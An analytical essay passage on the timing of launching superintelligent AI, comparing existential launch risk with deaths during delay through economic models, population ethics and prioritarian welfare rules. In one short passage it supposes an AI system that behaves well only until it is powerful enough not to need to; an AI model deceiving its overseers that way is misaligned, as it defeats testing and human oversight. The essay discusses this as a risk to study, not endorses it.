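Two formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft do not follow from its expressions for expected welfare, so these figures come from maximising those expressions directly. They are consistent with his general conclusions that laboratory research gives the optimist a reason to wait, and that learning through use makes the optimist more cautious but leads the pessimist to adopt some AI to learn from it.

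The two papers therefore give different advice mainly because they disagree about whether evidence arrives without adoption. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's older case for postponing development also depended on the assumption that information would arrive regardless of what the planner did.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate commentary, Gans recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. His argument is persuasive for harms such as job losses and misinformation, which depend on how millions of people respond and may not show up in a laboratory. He describes the harms behind the recent push for regulation as similar to those of earlier information technology.

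Society cannot learn from its own extinction, because no one would be left to use the lesson. A limited deployment can reveal lesser failures, but it provides little evidence about a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. Letting time pass, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, does not help on its own either. If the danger comes all at once at launch, 20 years without a disaster beforehand are no evidence that the launch will be safe, so the evidence has to come from research and testing.

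In these models, poor tests weaken the case for waiting. In the example with a 20% chance of harm, the planner waits if the laboratory would find at least 37% of harms, and otherwise adopts AI fully at once. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases, but waiting for a weak laboratory's results is less useful. Someone who finds it absurd to launch because the tests are bad should conclude that better tests are urgent, or that the planner's objective leaves something out.

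Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule between the two approaches. A regulator first decides whether to release a system immediately or try it in a restricted setting, then uses the results to release or withdraw it. They find that taxing developers for expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

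### Acting on a failed test

Bostrom writes that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results affect deployment. In the earlier example, a fixed delay of 9.4 years gave a life expectancy of 910 years, and one test raised it to 972 because a failure led to a 14-year delay. If decision-makers launch immediately even after a failure, life expectancy is 700 years, no better than launching immediately without a test. The testing rule therefore beats the fixed date only if the chance that they will delay after a failure is above 77%. The comparison favors the fixed date because it assumes they would keep to it, and people who would ignore a failed test might not wait 9.4 years either.

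Developers could also comply with a rule but defeat its purpose by repeating a test until the system passes. Under Bostrom's assumption, a system with an 80% risk passes one test in five. If a developer may run the test ten times and launch after any pass, that system has an 89% chance of passing at least once. The rule therefore has to count every result, and the developer has to decide before the first test how many tests to run, what counts as a failure and what will happen after one. Someone must also have the authority to hold back a finished system for years if it keeps failing, even while many people are waiting for the cures it could provide.

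## What changes when people not yet born count?

Most of the calculations so far count only people alive today. A catastrophic launch would also prevent every later generation from existing, and on the impersonal view this is by far the greater loss.

### Ten million years of delay, or ten

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, first estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement, which seems to favor haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars, and he supposes that ten billion people could live around each. If humanity will one day settle them all, each second of delay means more than ten trillion potential lives are lost. If simulated minds count too, his estimate rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

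Counting people not yet born makes the case for safety even stronger. If the future lasts T years, a delay of D years loses only D/T of it, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the future in expectation, which justifies a delay of up to T/100 years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a hundredth of one billion is ten million, so Bostrom values a one-percentage-point reduction at more than ten million years of delay. He concludes that utilitarians who want to maximise total welfare should simply minimise existential risk.

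The argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up good lives without giving them less weight because there are many of them or because they come late. Bostrom thinks it still holds with some time discounting, but the discount rate has to be low. Even at 1% a year, settling the galaxies one year later loses 1% of their value, so cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies only a year's delay.

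Bostrom's figure of ten million years also holds only if nothing else can destroy humanity during the delay. If the background existential risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting even 10,000 years. Each year of delay would lower the chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point, so cutting AI risk by one percentage point would justify only about ten years of delay, a millionth of Bostrom's figure. His advice to minimise existential risk still stands, because the risk during the delay is existential risk too.

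A background risk of 0.1% is in line with Ord's guesses in *The Precipice* (2020). His figures for dangers other than AI, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, combine to about 9% over a century.

### Waiting until the safety gains run out

Binder's 2021 model balances these two dangers. Humanity survives the wait with probability exp(−xt), and the launch then succeeds with probability 1 − p(t). Binder assumes that a successful launch secures humanity's future for good and that a failed one ends it. He ignores everything else, so the planner maximises

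exp(−xt) × [1 − p(t)]

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the rate x and raises the second at the rate −p′(t)/[1 − p(t)], the proportional gain in the chance of success. The planner should launch when the two rates are equal. If safety work cuts the risk by a constant proportion each year, this happens when r·p/(1 − p) = x, so the launch threshold is

p* = x/(x + r)

If background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by a tenth each year, the threshold is an AI risk of 0.94%. The best delay is 29 years if AI risk starts at 20%, and almost 38 years if it starts at 50%.

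When people not yet born count, a much smaller cut in risk justifies a year's delay. At a launch risk of 20%, waiting one more year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.08 percentage points. When only people now alive count, the required cut is 0.54 points, assuming realistic death rates.

Yet Binder's planner would accept any risk short of certain doom if the alternative were never to launch. A constant background risk eventually destroys humanity, so even a 1% chance of success is better than none. The break-even risk is therefore higher than the 97% Bostrom calculates for the living, while the launch threshold is far lower. Counting future people affects when to launch much more than whether to launch.

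The result also depends on whether safety progress slows as risk falls. McAleese guessed that superintelligence created in 2022 would have carried a 50% existential risk, and that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. The yearly gain would then stay ten times larger than an annual background risk of 0.1%, so the planner should wait about 50 years, until the problem is solved. In Binder's version, each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Once the risk is near 1%, another year removes only about 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than the background risk adds.

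### One condition for both views

We can combine the two perspectives by letting k be the weight of future people relative to the living. If k is 10, securing the lives of everyone who might be born later is worth ten times as much as giving people now alive the benefits of a successful launch. The following calculation is our own and combines Bostrom's timing model with Binder's.

A living person benefits if they survive until the launch and the launch succeeds. Future people benefit if humanity survives until the launch and the launch succeeds. The value of launching after t years is then

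V(t) = [1 − p(t)] × [exp(−m0·t) + k·exp(−xt)]

This leaves out the years people live before the launch and the small risk of death after it, which hardly affect the result. Waiting slightly longer today makes the launch safer, which is worth r·p·(1 + k). It also loses some of the living, at a rate of m0(1 − p), and risks the whole future, at a rate of xk(1 − p). The gain and the losses are equal when

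p/(1 − p) = (m0 + xk)/[r(1 + k)]

The planner should launch once p/(1 − p) falls to this level. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the individual death rate, m0, and the hazard of human extinction, x, divided by the rate of safety progress. A higher k shifts weight from m0 to x.

| Weight of future people (k) | Threshold, 2.5% hazard | Threshold, 0.76% hazard | Delay from 20%, 0.76% hazard |
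|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 6.7% | 10 years |
| 1 | 11% | 3.9% | 15 years |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 25 years |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 28 years |
| No limit | 0.9% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The first row differs slightly from the earlier thresholds of 18.6% and 6.1% because of the simplification. The delays assume that k stays constant, as it would for a planner who always counts whoever is alive at the time. If we instead set k relative to the people alive today, it rises as they die, and the delays for the middle rows become somewhat longer.

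Extinction would also kill everyone alive, so m0 can never be lower than x, and counting future people never raises the threshold in this model. The two views would agree if the background risk were as high as the ordinary death rate, because humanity would then be as likely to go extinct in a given year as a person is to die. A background risk of 1% a year, ten times the figure in the table, would raise the bottom row to 8.7%.

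### How large is the future?

Simply adding up life-years gives a high k. If a population of today's size lasted a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, its life-years would outnumber those of everyone now alive, at 1,400 years each, by about 700 to one. Bostrom's supercluster would make the ratio vastly larger.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such estimates greatly overstate what we gain by reducing risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he considers a world with the same risk of extinction, R, every century. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect 1/R centuries in total, including this one. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of survival by R, so it adds R × 1/R, or one century of value. The gain is the same whether R is 1% or 50%. Someone who believes that extinction is likely in every century therefore has less reason to make this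 one safe than they might suppose.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. Thorstad argues that this claim needs good evidence that the risk will fall that far and stay there. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he adds that many calculations ignore the other risks that would remain, or assume the population will grow to fill the available space. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk below about one in 200 million a year.

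Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends the time of perils. If the background risk instead stays at 0.1% a year afterward, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. At about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born in that time, about 16 times the present population. If each of them counts as much as a person now alive, k is about 16.

This is much less than 700, but it does not favour an earlier launch. Thorstad's pessimism also removes the main reason to hurry for future people's sake. If the background risk is the same before and after launch, they lose nothing from a one-year delay, and the term xk drops out of the condition. With the 0.76% hazard, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, less than half of what it would be if the launch made humanity permanently safe.

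His objection would matter more for deciding how much money to spend on safety. Deciding when to launch doesn't require astronomical numbers, because the thresholds for k = 100 and for an unlimited k are almost the same. People who disagree about whether the future is worth a thousand or a trillion times as much as the present can therefore still agree on a launch date.

### When speed makes the future safer

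Growth can also affect the background risk. As Bostrom summarises Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more reason to protect their lives, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth brings this spending sooner, so it may raise humanity's long-run chance of survival even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

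Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a yearly extinction risk of 0.2%, which takes 100 years at the present speed. The chance of surviving it is 82%. If progress is twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the stage takes 50 years and the chance rises to 90%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this case for speed when the danger comes from existing technologies.

If the danger comes from each new invention instead, doubling the speed of development also doubles the yearly risk, and the chance of survival stays at 82%. Speed becomes harmful if safety research needs calendar time, because faster development leaves less time to make each invention safe.

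The launch of transformative AI looks most like the last case. Suppose five more years of safety work would lower launch risk from 8.5% to 5%. Skipping those years would avoid half a percentage point of background risk but add 3.5 points of launch risk. The growth models therefore support raising productivity across the economy, including in medicine and safety research, more than they support skipping safety work on a particular system. They also assume that a richer society will spend more on safety, which may not happen if the firms that decide how much to spend don't bear most of the losses.

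### Why the weight might be zero

In *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), the philosopher Jan Narveson defended the idea behind person-affecting views, that making people happy is morally good but creating happy people is morally neutral. On this view, someone who dies of cancer during a pause loses the rest of their life, while someone who is never conceived loses nothing and has no complaint.

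This argument has some force because the sacrifice is large. If the death rate of people now alive rises as they age, about a third of them, or 2.7 billion people, would die during the 29-year delay that Binder's model recommends. A commenter on Bostrom's post rejected the suggestion that person-affecting views are selfish. The commenter wrote that people who devote their lives to helping others hold such views sincerely, and that it is far from obvious that altruism means creating new happy people while existing ones suffer.

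A different launch date would also change when couples meet and conceive, so within a few generations the population would be entirely different. Nearly all future people would owe their existence to the date we chose, so that date could not have made them worse off. Bostrom noted in 2003 that on the person-affecting view, effects on which people come to exist therefore give us no general moral reason to act.

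Parfit, who named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons*, thought it counted against such views. He imagined a community that chooses a convenient energy policy whose buried waste kills thousands of people centuries later. The victims would never have been born under the safer policy, and their lives are worth living, so the choice makes none of them worse off, but it still seems wrong. If that judgement is right, an act can be bad because of its effects on future people even when it harms no particular person, and setting k at zero is hard to justify.

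Another critic of Bostrom's post asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way. They would have gambled everything on tenuous chances of immortality, he wrote, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The numbers bear him out. Suppose an elixir has a 1% chance of giving everyone a 1,400-year life and some chance q of killing everyone, and otherwise does nothing. If people have 40 years left, using it raises their life expectancy as long as

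0.01 × 1,400 + (0.99 − q) × 40 > 40

which holds for any q below 34%. Someone who counts only the living and is neutral towards risk should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a one-in-a-hundred chance of very long life. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, they should still accept almost 5%. A defender could reply that no earlier generation had even a 1% chance. That is probably true, but it makes the survival of later generations a matter of luck.

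### The dispute over Bostrom's restriction

Häggström argues that Bostrom can disown a reckless conclusion because one passage limits the paper to existing people. He calls this passage "a kind of deniability clause". He also faults Bostrom for publishing the case for haste first and postponing the analysis that counts future generations. That analysis may come too late if someone launches a misaligned system in the meantime.

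The 2026 paper's focus on people alive today has a precedent in Bostrom's own work, although Häggström also describes that focus as very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. In 2003, Bostrom wrote that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He thought it unreasonable to assign less than about a 1% chance to some people then alive benefiting from space settlement, and argued that this chance should lead the person-affecting utilitarian to emphasise speed. The 2026 paper quantifies that trade-off.

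In the forum discussion, Bostrom defended the restriction by arguing that if ethics is complicated, it can help to isolate one element and work out what it implies, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. He also argued that actual policy rests on a far narrower basis than the interests of all existing people. Voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and not much to foreigners alive today. He granted that governments follow no single moral view, but thought that benefiting current citizens describes their conduct better than neutral concern for everyone who might ever live.

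The critic who had brought up earlier generations answered that countries plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He also said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy until they die. Bostrom's reply doesn't address this distinction. The critic thought almost any politician would regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe, even if nobody alive suffered from it.

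Bostrom's first defence is sound within its limits, since philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold. The second shows at most that k is small in practice, and a small k can still matter. With actual death rates, a k of 1 lowers the launch threshold from 6.7% to 3.9%, but a k of 0.1 lowers it only to 6.2%.

### What living people want for the future

We can give future people some weight without settling whether merely possible people have moral claims. Many living people want their families and humanity to continue, and a criterion that serves the living could include those wishes. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do, from medical research to art, would seem pointless if we knew humanity would end soon after our deaths. On this account, k measures how much living people care about future generations.

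One commenter on Bostrom's post doubted that people care much about those not yet born. He argued that birth rates are falling around the world, people save little for the distant future, and politics is mostly about the living. He also cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, in which most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that going from 80% killed to everyone killed was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% killed. Among participants told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future, about three-quarters thought so.

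The study therefore supports neither a k of zero nor a high k. People's answers depend on whether they have the long future in mind, and the researchers did not ask them how many years of their own lives they would give up for it. Falling birth rates are also weak evidence about k, because someone can want humanity to survive without wanting another child.

### Fairness to people born later

Fairness to future people does not require maximizing total value. We could hold that a person born in 2150 has the same claim on us as one born in 1990 without believing that we should bring as many people as possible into existence.

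In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He was writing about how much a nation should save, where savers and beneficiaries may belong to different generations. Discounting one's own later years may be imprudent, but discounting other people by their date of birth also treats them unequally. Cowen and Parfit extended the argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They wrote that if later benefits are less certain or go to richer people, we should count those facts directly, because the date itself has no moral importance.

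Kenneth Arrow argued in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999) that a generation may give itself some priority over later ones, much as individuals may favour themselves and their families. Complete impartiality between generations can require the living to give up most of their income for people who will be richer than they are.

We can translate a birth-date discount into a value of k. If 130 million people are born each year and each has as much at stake in a launch as someone now alive, a discount rate of d makes all future people together worth 130 million/d of us. With the 0.76% hazard and a 10% yearly cut in risk, the results are:

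| Yearly discount by birth date | Weight of a person born in 100 years | k | Launch threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 37% | 1.6 | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 16 | 1.3% |
| 0% | 100% | No limit | 0.9% |

A planner who counts people not yet born should launch later than one who ignores them, even if the first planner discounts future people by 3% a year, which Ramsey would have thought indefensible.

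The other fairness concern is that successors would inherit a danger they had no part in choosing and cannot undo. This concern applies more clearly to a launch that appears to succeed but leaves a lasting risk than to a catastrophe at launch, which would leave no successors. In Jones's second growth model, a planner who discounts the future is willing to accept a permanent extinction hazard of 0.15% a year in return for unlimited consumption. At that rate, humanity would have a less than even chance of lasting 500 years. The first generation would choose this risk and enjoy the benefits, while people born in the fifth century after launch would face the same yearly danger without having had any say.

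People born after the launch would probably owe their existence to it, so it would not have made them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that an act can violate someone's rights even if it was good for them on balance. If he is right, these people could still complain about a permanent and unnecessary danger, however much they enjoy being alive.

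Edith Brown Weiss, a scholar of international law, proposed in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) that each generation should preserve the range of options it passes on. This principle favours delay, because our successors can still launch a system that we hold back but cannot reverse our launch. It doesn't favour unlimited delay, because successors also inherit any engineered pathogens and weapons that accumulate while the world waits, and have no more say over those. Delay also burdens the living, many of whom die before the safer launch that their successors get. A fair rule has to limit that burden too, which the fully impersonal sum does not.

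### Deciding without knowing which view is right

A planner may be unsure whether future people count in this way. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends weighting the value of each option under each moral view by the probability that the view is correct. Suppose a planner gives the impersonal view a 10% chance and thinks that, if it is true, the future is worth 1,000 times as much as the benefits to the living. The combined k is 100, and the launch threshold is 1.0%. At a 1% chance, k is 10 and the threshold is 1.5%. The impersonal view largely determines the launch date even when the planner thinks it is almost certainly false, because the outcome is worth so much more if it is true.

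This assumes that both views measure value in the same units, and it isn't clear that they do. We could instead scale them so that a successful launch today has the same value on each. At even odds, k is then 1 and the threshold is 3.9%, compared with about 0.95% under the first method. The choice of scale changes the threshold about fourfold, and we can't determine by experiment which scale is right.

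Bostrom suggested another approach in a 2009 blog post, drawing on work with Ord. In a moral parliament, each moral view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. They can give way on questions that matter less to them in exchange for influence on those that matter more, and a view with few delegates doesn't win merely because it implies enormous stakes. Bostrom now describes the person-affecting stance as a possible caucus in such a parliament. One reader replied that a faction seemed to have taken over Bostrom's own parliament, since delegates who were still cooperating would have insisted on a few more sentences of warning in the paper.

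A compromise on the launch date looks feasible because neither side loses much by moving partway toward the other's preferred date. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the background risk is 0.1%, and the death rate of people now alive rises from 0.76% as before.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance that a living person reaches and survives the launch | Chance that humanity does |
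|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 years | 8.3% | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| 15 years | 4.1% | 82.3% | 94.5% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 66.7% | 96.2% |

Living people do best with the first date, but humanity is most likely to survive with the last. Moving from 8.3 years to 15 lowers a living person's chances by less than three percentage points and raises humanity's by more than three and a half. Moving from 20 years to 29 lowers a living person's chances by 11 points and raises humanity's by only 0.6. Delegates for future people could give up those last nine years in return for more spending on safety research. Delegates for the living could accept a longer wait in return for more work on ageing and cryonics, which would save some of the people who would otherwise die during it.

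The parliament has no agreed rule for choosing among such bargains, and the outcome depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If the system launches at once by default, the delegates for the future have to make large concessions for each year of delay. If nobody may launch without an agreement, the delegates for the living have to make the large concessions to get a launch.

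## Which living people gain from early deployment, and who bears the risk?

People alive today would disagree about the launch date even if each cared only about their own lifespan. In Bostrom's basic model, someone with ten years left has a 10% annual risk of death, and someone with 60 years left has a risk of about 1.7%. If safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth each year, the first person prefers to launch once that probability is below about 48%, and the second once it is below about 13%. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the first wants to launch immediately, while the second wants to wait about four years.

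A person with ten years left to live and a person with 60 years left hardly disagree about whether to launch at all. The break-even risk is 99% for the first and 96% for the second, because a 1,400-year life is much longer than what either has left.

### Old and young

A constant hazard understates the conflict over timing, because young people rarely die soon. Suppose that the yearly death rate from ageing doubles every eight years of life and reaches 5% at age 80, roughly the pattern in rich countries. Everyone also faces the 0.07% a year that Bostrom expects to remain after launch. An 80-year-old then has about ten years left, and a 20-year-old has almost 60. If the catastrophe probability starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, their chances of living to see the launch and surviving it are:

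| Age now | Launch today | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Best delay for life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 88% | 92% | 95% | 23 years |
| 40 | 80% | 87% | 90% | 88% | 14 years |
| 60 | 80% | 83% | 80% | 60% | 5 years |
| 80 | 80% | 64% | 42% | 7% | None |

The 20-year-old now wants to wait 23 years instead of four. A healthy 20-year-old's death rate is already about what Bostrom expects after launch, so until middle age they lose almost nothing by waiting. A 20-year delay raises their chance of survival by 15 percentage points but nearly eliminates the 80-year-old's.

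Family ties reduce the conflict between old and young over timing. An 80-year-old may prefer later deployment for her grandchildren's sake, and a 20-year-old may prefer earlier deployment for his grandmother's. Bostrom expects these two kinds of concern to roughly balance.

### Illness and poverty

Illness has the same effect as old age, but the effect can be far stronger. A patient with one year to live has a launch threshold of about 90%. At a 20% risk, waiting one year lowers her chance of reaching and surviving the launch from 80% to 30%.

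Bostrom also expects poor people to favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain from the abundance that might follow. This is plausible for the choice between launching and never launching. But poverty makes much difference to the timing only if people discount future benefits, because otherwise the quality of life after launch hardly affects the threshold.

His other argument is that poor people can expect to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years, but Bostrom maintains that a gap remains.

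However, the launch threshold depends on the current death rate rather than on remaining years of life, and the death rate is usually low in young populations. About 1.3% of people in Japan die each year, compared with about 0.7% in India. If risk falls by 10% a year, today's threshold is about 10% for the average person in Japan and less than 6% for the average person in India. Nigeria is an exception, with a young population but a death rate above 1% because many children die. Bostrom's argument holds within a country, where a poor person usually has a higher death rate than a rich person of the same age, but it may fail or even reverse between countries.

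### Does priority for the worse off shorten the wait?

Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, Adler describes the usual formula, which transforms each person's well-being using a function that rises ever more slowly, then adds up the results. With a square root function, raising one person's well-being from 0 to 100 units counts as much as raising another's from 100 to 400.

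Bostrom argues that a prioritarian should launch earlier than someone who weights everyone equally, because the worse off gain more from a successful launch and people who are old or sick cannot wait for better odds. He does not model this argument, and he admits that it depends on what makes someone worse off.

In a simplified world, nine people in ten are 28 years old, have 50 years left and face a death rate of 0.34% a year. The tenth is 75, has 11 years left and faces a rate of 4.5%. The average death rate is then close to the actual 0.76%. If we weight each person in inverse proportion to the number of years we use to judge how well off they are, the launch threshold depends on the weighted average death rate.

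| What makes someone worse off | Weight of a 75-year-old relative to a 28-year-old | Launch threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 1 | 6.1% |
| Fewer years remaining | 4.5 | 13.6% |
| Fewer years already lived | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| A shorter total lifespan, with today's medicine | 0.91 | 5.8% |
| A shorter total lifespan, if the young will live to 90 | 1.05 | 6.2% |

Giving priority to people with few years left more than doubles the threshold, as Bostrom predicts. Giving priority to people who have lived fewer years lowers it by about a third, but Bostrom rejects this second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it.

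*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that suggests the opposite. A drug can give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old, and many people would give it to the 20-year-old. The two examples are compatible if total lifespan is what matters. Both of Bostrom's patients would die at 30 without treatment, whereas those in *Fair innings?* would die at 20 and 70.

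Total lifespan is therefore the most defensible of these measures, but using it barely changes the launch threshold. Bostrom thinks it favours haste in wealthy countries, because future medical progress will help the young most and leave people now around 80 with the shortest total lifespans. He is unsure about poor countries, where many infants die. Adler and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their model has no medical progress. In it, people young and old face the same risks at each age, so an older person, who has already survived some of them, can expect a longer total lifespan than a younger one. In the simplified world, the threshold is close to 6% under either assumption.

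Bostrom points out that a breakthrough in ordinary medicine could lead a prioritarian to favor an earlier launch. If people who survive another 30 years will live to 200 without superintelligence, those who die before then are much worse off than the rest, so a prioritarian would give them more weight.

Illness gives a clearer prioritarian reason for early deployment than age does. A 28-year-old with a year to live has fewer years left, and will have a shorter life, than other people her age. She has lived as long as they have, so every measure in the table gives her at least as much weight as them.

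### A full cup or a fair innings

On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. Adopting this view would change the case for launching more than any of the weights above. The 20-year-old in the first table can expect to live about 46.7 of the 50 years before 70 without a launch, and 49.1 after a successful one. The break-even risk for that person is therefore 1 − 46.7/49.1, or about 5%, compared with 96% if every year counts. People over 70 have no years to gain on this view, though a launch might still improve the quality of their lives.

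Bostrom agrees that the full-cup view would favour a much later launch, but he thinks it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of ability that now come with it. If a treatment restored an 80-year-old's health and friends, there would be no obvious reason for her extra years to lose their value. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

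The study is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 has little value, since these patients were reluctant to give it up even in poor health. Like the surveys behind the risk-aversion curve, it covers only ordinary lifespans, but the case for launching doesn't depend on people living for extra centuries. If extra years keep their value until age 150, the 20-year-old's break-even risk rises from 5% to 53%.

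The fair-innings argument sounds similar but is about fairness. The philosopher John Harris set it out in *The Value of Life* (1985), and the economist Alan Williams developed it in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). In the version by Harris that Adler and colleagues quote, everyone should have an equal chance of reaching a normal lifespan, and life beyond that is "the sort of bonus which may be canceled" if others need help to get that far. Harris can accept that the bonus years are good, so Bostrom's defence of their value does not refute the argument.

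Fair innings also gives a different break-even risk, because it counts the chance of reaching the threshold age. The same 20-year-old has about a 76% chance of reaching 70 without a launch and a 96.5% chance after a successful one, so launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below 21%. Someone with an even chance of reaching 70 could accept a risk of up to 48%. Fair innings therefore favours an early launch for people likely to die young, many of whom are poor or sick, and delay for healthy young people. Deaths of people over 70 during the wait count for much less.

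Bostrom notes that a fair innings would get longer if the normal lifespan did. If 500 years became normal, someone who died at 85 just before the launch would have missed most of a fair share of life. Defenders of the fair-innings view therefore have to say whether they mean today's normal lifespan or the one after launch, because the two have opposite implications for the old.

### Scattered deaths and one shared gamble

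People die one by one during a delay, while a failed launch kills everyone together. Whether that difference matters depends on whether we give priority to people with poor prospects or to people who fare badly in a given outcome. Under ex ante prioritarianism, we give extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low. Under ex post prioritarianism, we evaluate each possible outcome, giving extra weight to the people who fare badly in it, and then average over the outcomes. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Winkler drew a similar distinction between a fair process and a fair pattern of deaths.

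Adler and colleagues explain that no prioritarian rule has every property we might want. The ex ante rule approves any policy that improves everyone's prospects, but it sometimes ranks the policy with the worse distribution of outcomes higher. The ex post rule avoids that problem but sometimes rejects a policy that everyone would choose for themselves.

In the world of 28- and 75-year-olds, if the logarithm of total lifespan measures how well each life goes, the ex ante rule gives a threshold of about 6.0%, almost the same as equal weights. When the risk is that low, launching gives people of both ages an expected lifespan of more than 1,300 years, so neither group has much worse prospects than the other. The ex post rule lowers the threshold to 4.8%, because it gives great weight to the outcome in which most people die at 28. Bostrom gets the opposite result because he judges who is worse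 off by the lives people would have without superintelligence. In a standard prioritarian formula, who is worse off depends instead on the lives people have under the policy in question.

Neither rule yet distinguishes deaths that occur together from deaths that occur separately. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney studied this question in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. Giving each an independent 50% risk is fairer and keeps the expected number of deaths at one, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. Keeney proved that anyone who prefers to equalise risks in this way must also prefer a gamble over the number of deaths to a certain number with the same average. Someone averse to catastrophes prefers the certain number, so the two attitudes conflict.

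His proof assumes that the risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that the conflict need not arise when risks are dependent. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each faces a 50% risk and exactly one dies. If the toss instead decides whether both live or both die, each still faces a 50% risk, but the chance that both die is also 50%, the highest those individual risks allow. A launch that would kill either everyone or no one is like the second coin toss.

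An example with ten people and one expected death makes the dispute easier to follow. A survivor has 100 units of well-being, someone who dies has zero, and any rule that needs a function that flattens as its input grows uses the square root. One rule, which the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), calculates the level of well-being that would make each outcome just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. The catastrophe-averse rule takes the square root of the group's total well-being in each outcome and averages the results. Scores are comparable only within a column.

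| How the risk falls | Ex ante prioritarian | Fleurbaey's rule | Catastrophe-averse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person dies | 90.0 | 81.0 | 30.0 |
| A lottery picks one person to die | 94.9 | 81.0 | 30.0 |
| Each person faces a separate 10% risk | 94.9 | 81.9 | 29.96 |
| One 10% risk that all ten die | 94.9 | 90.0 | 28.5 |

The expected number of deaths and the ordinary ex post prioritarian score are the same in every row. The ex ante rule gives a row a lower score only if it singles someone out. Fleurbaey's rule scores the shared gamble much higher than the other options because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. The catastrophe-averse rule ranks it last. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, show more generally that the plain utilitarian, ex ante and ordinary ex post prioritarian rules are not catastrophe-averse. A rule becomes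 catastrophe-averse if it applies a flattening function to the group's total.

These rules give quite different launch dates. The simplified model gives a threshold of 6.7% at the actual death rate. In that model, Fleurbaey's rule counts scattered deaths twice as heavily as an equal share of a common risk, which raises the threshold to about 13%. The catastrophe-averse rule counts them half as heavily, which lowers it to about 3.5%. Concern for equality can therefore favour an earlier launch, though it may seem odd to value equality when it means that everyone is dead.

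Surveys don't settle which attitude is right. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) tested Keeney's idea and found that most people were averse to catastrophes. But Adler, Hammitt and Treich cite later studies in which the public did not want governments to spend more per life on preventing catastrophes. None of these studies covered human extinction, which would also prevent future generations from being born.

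### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

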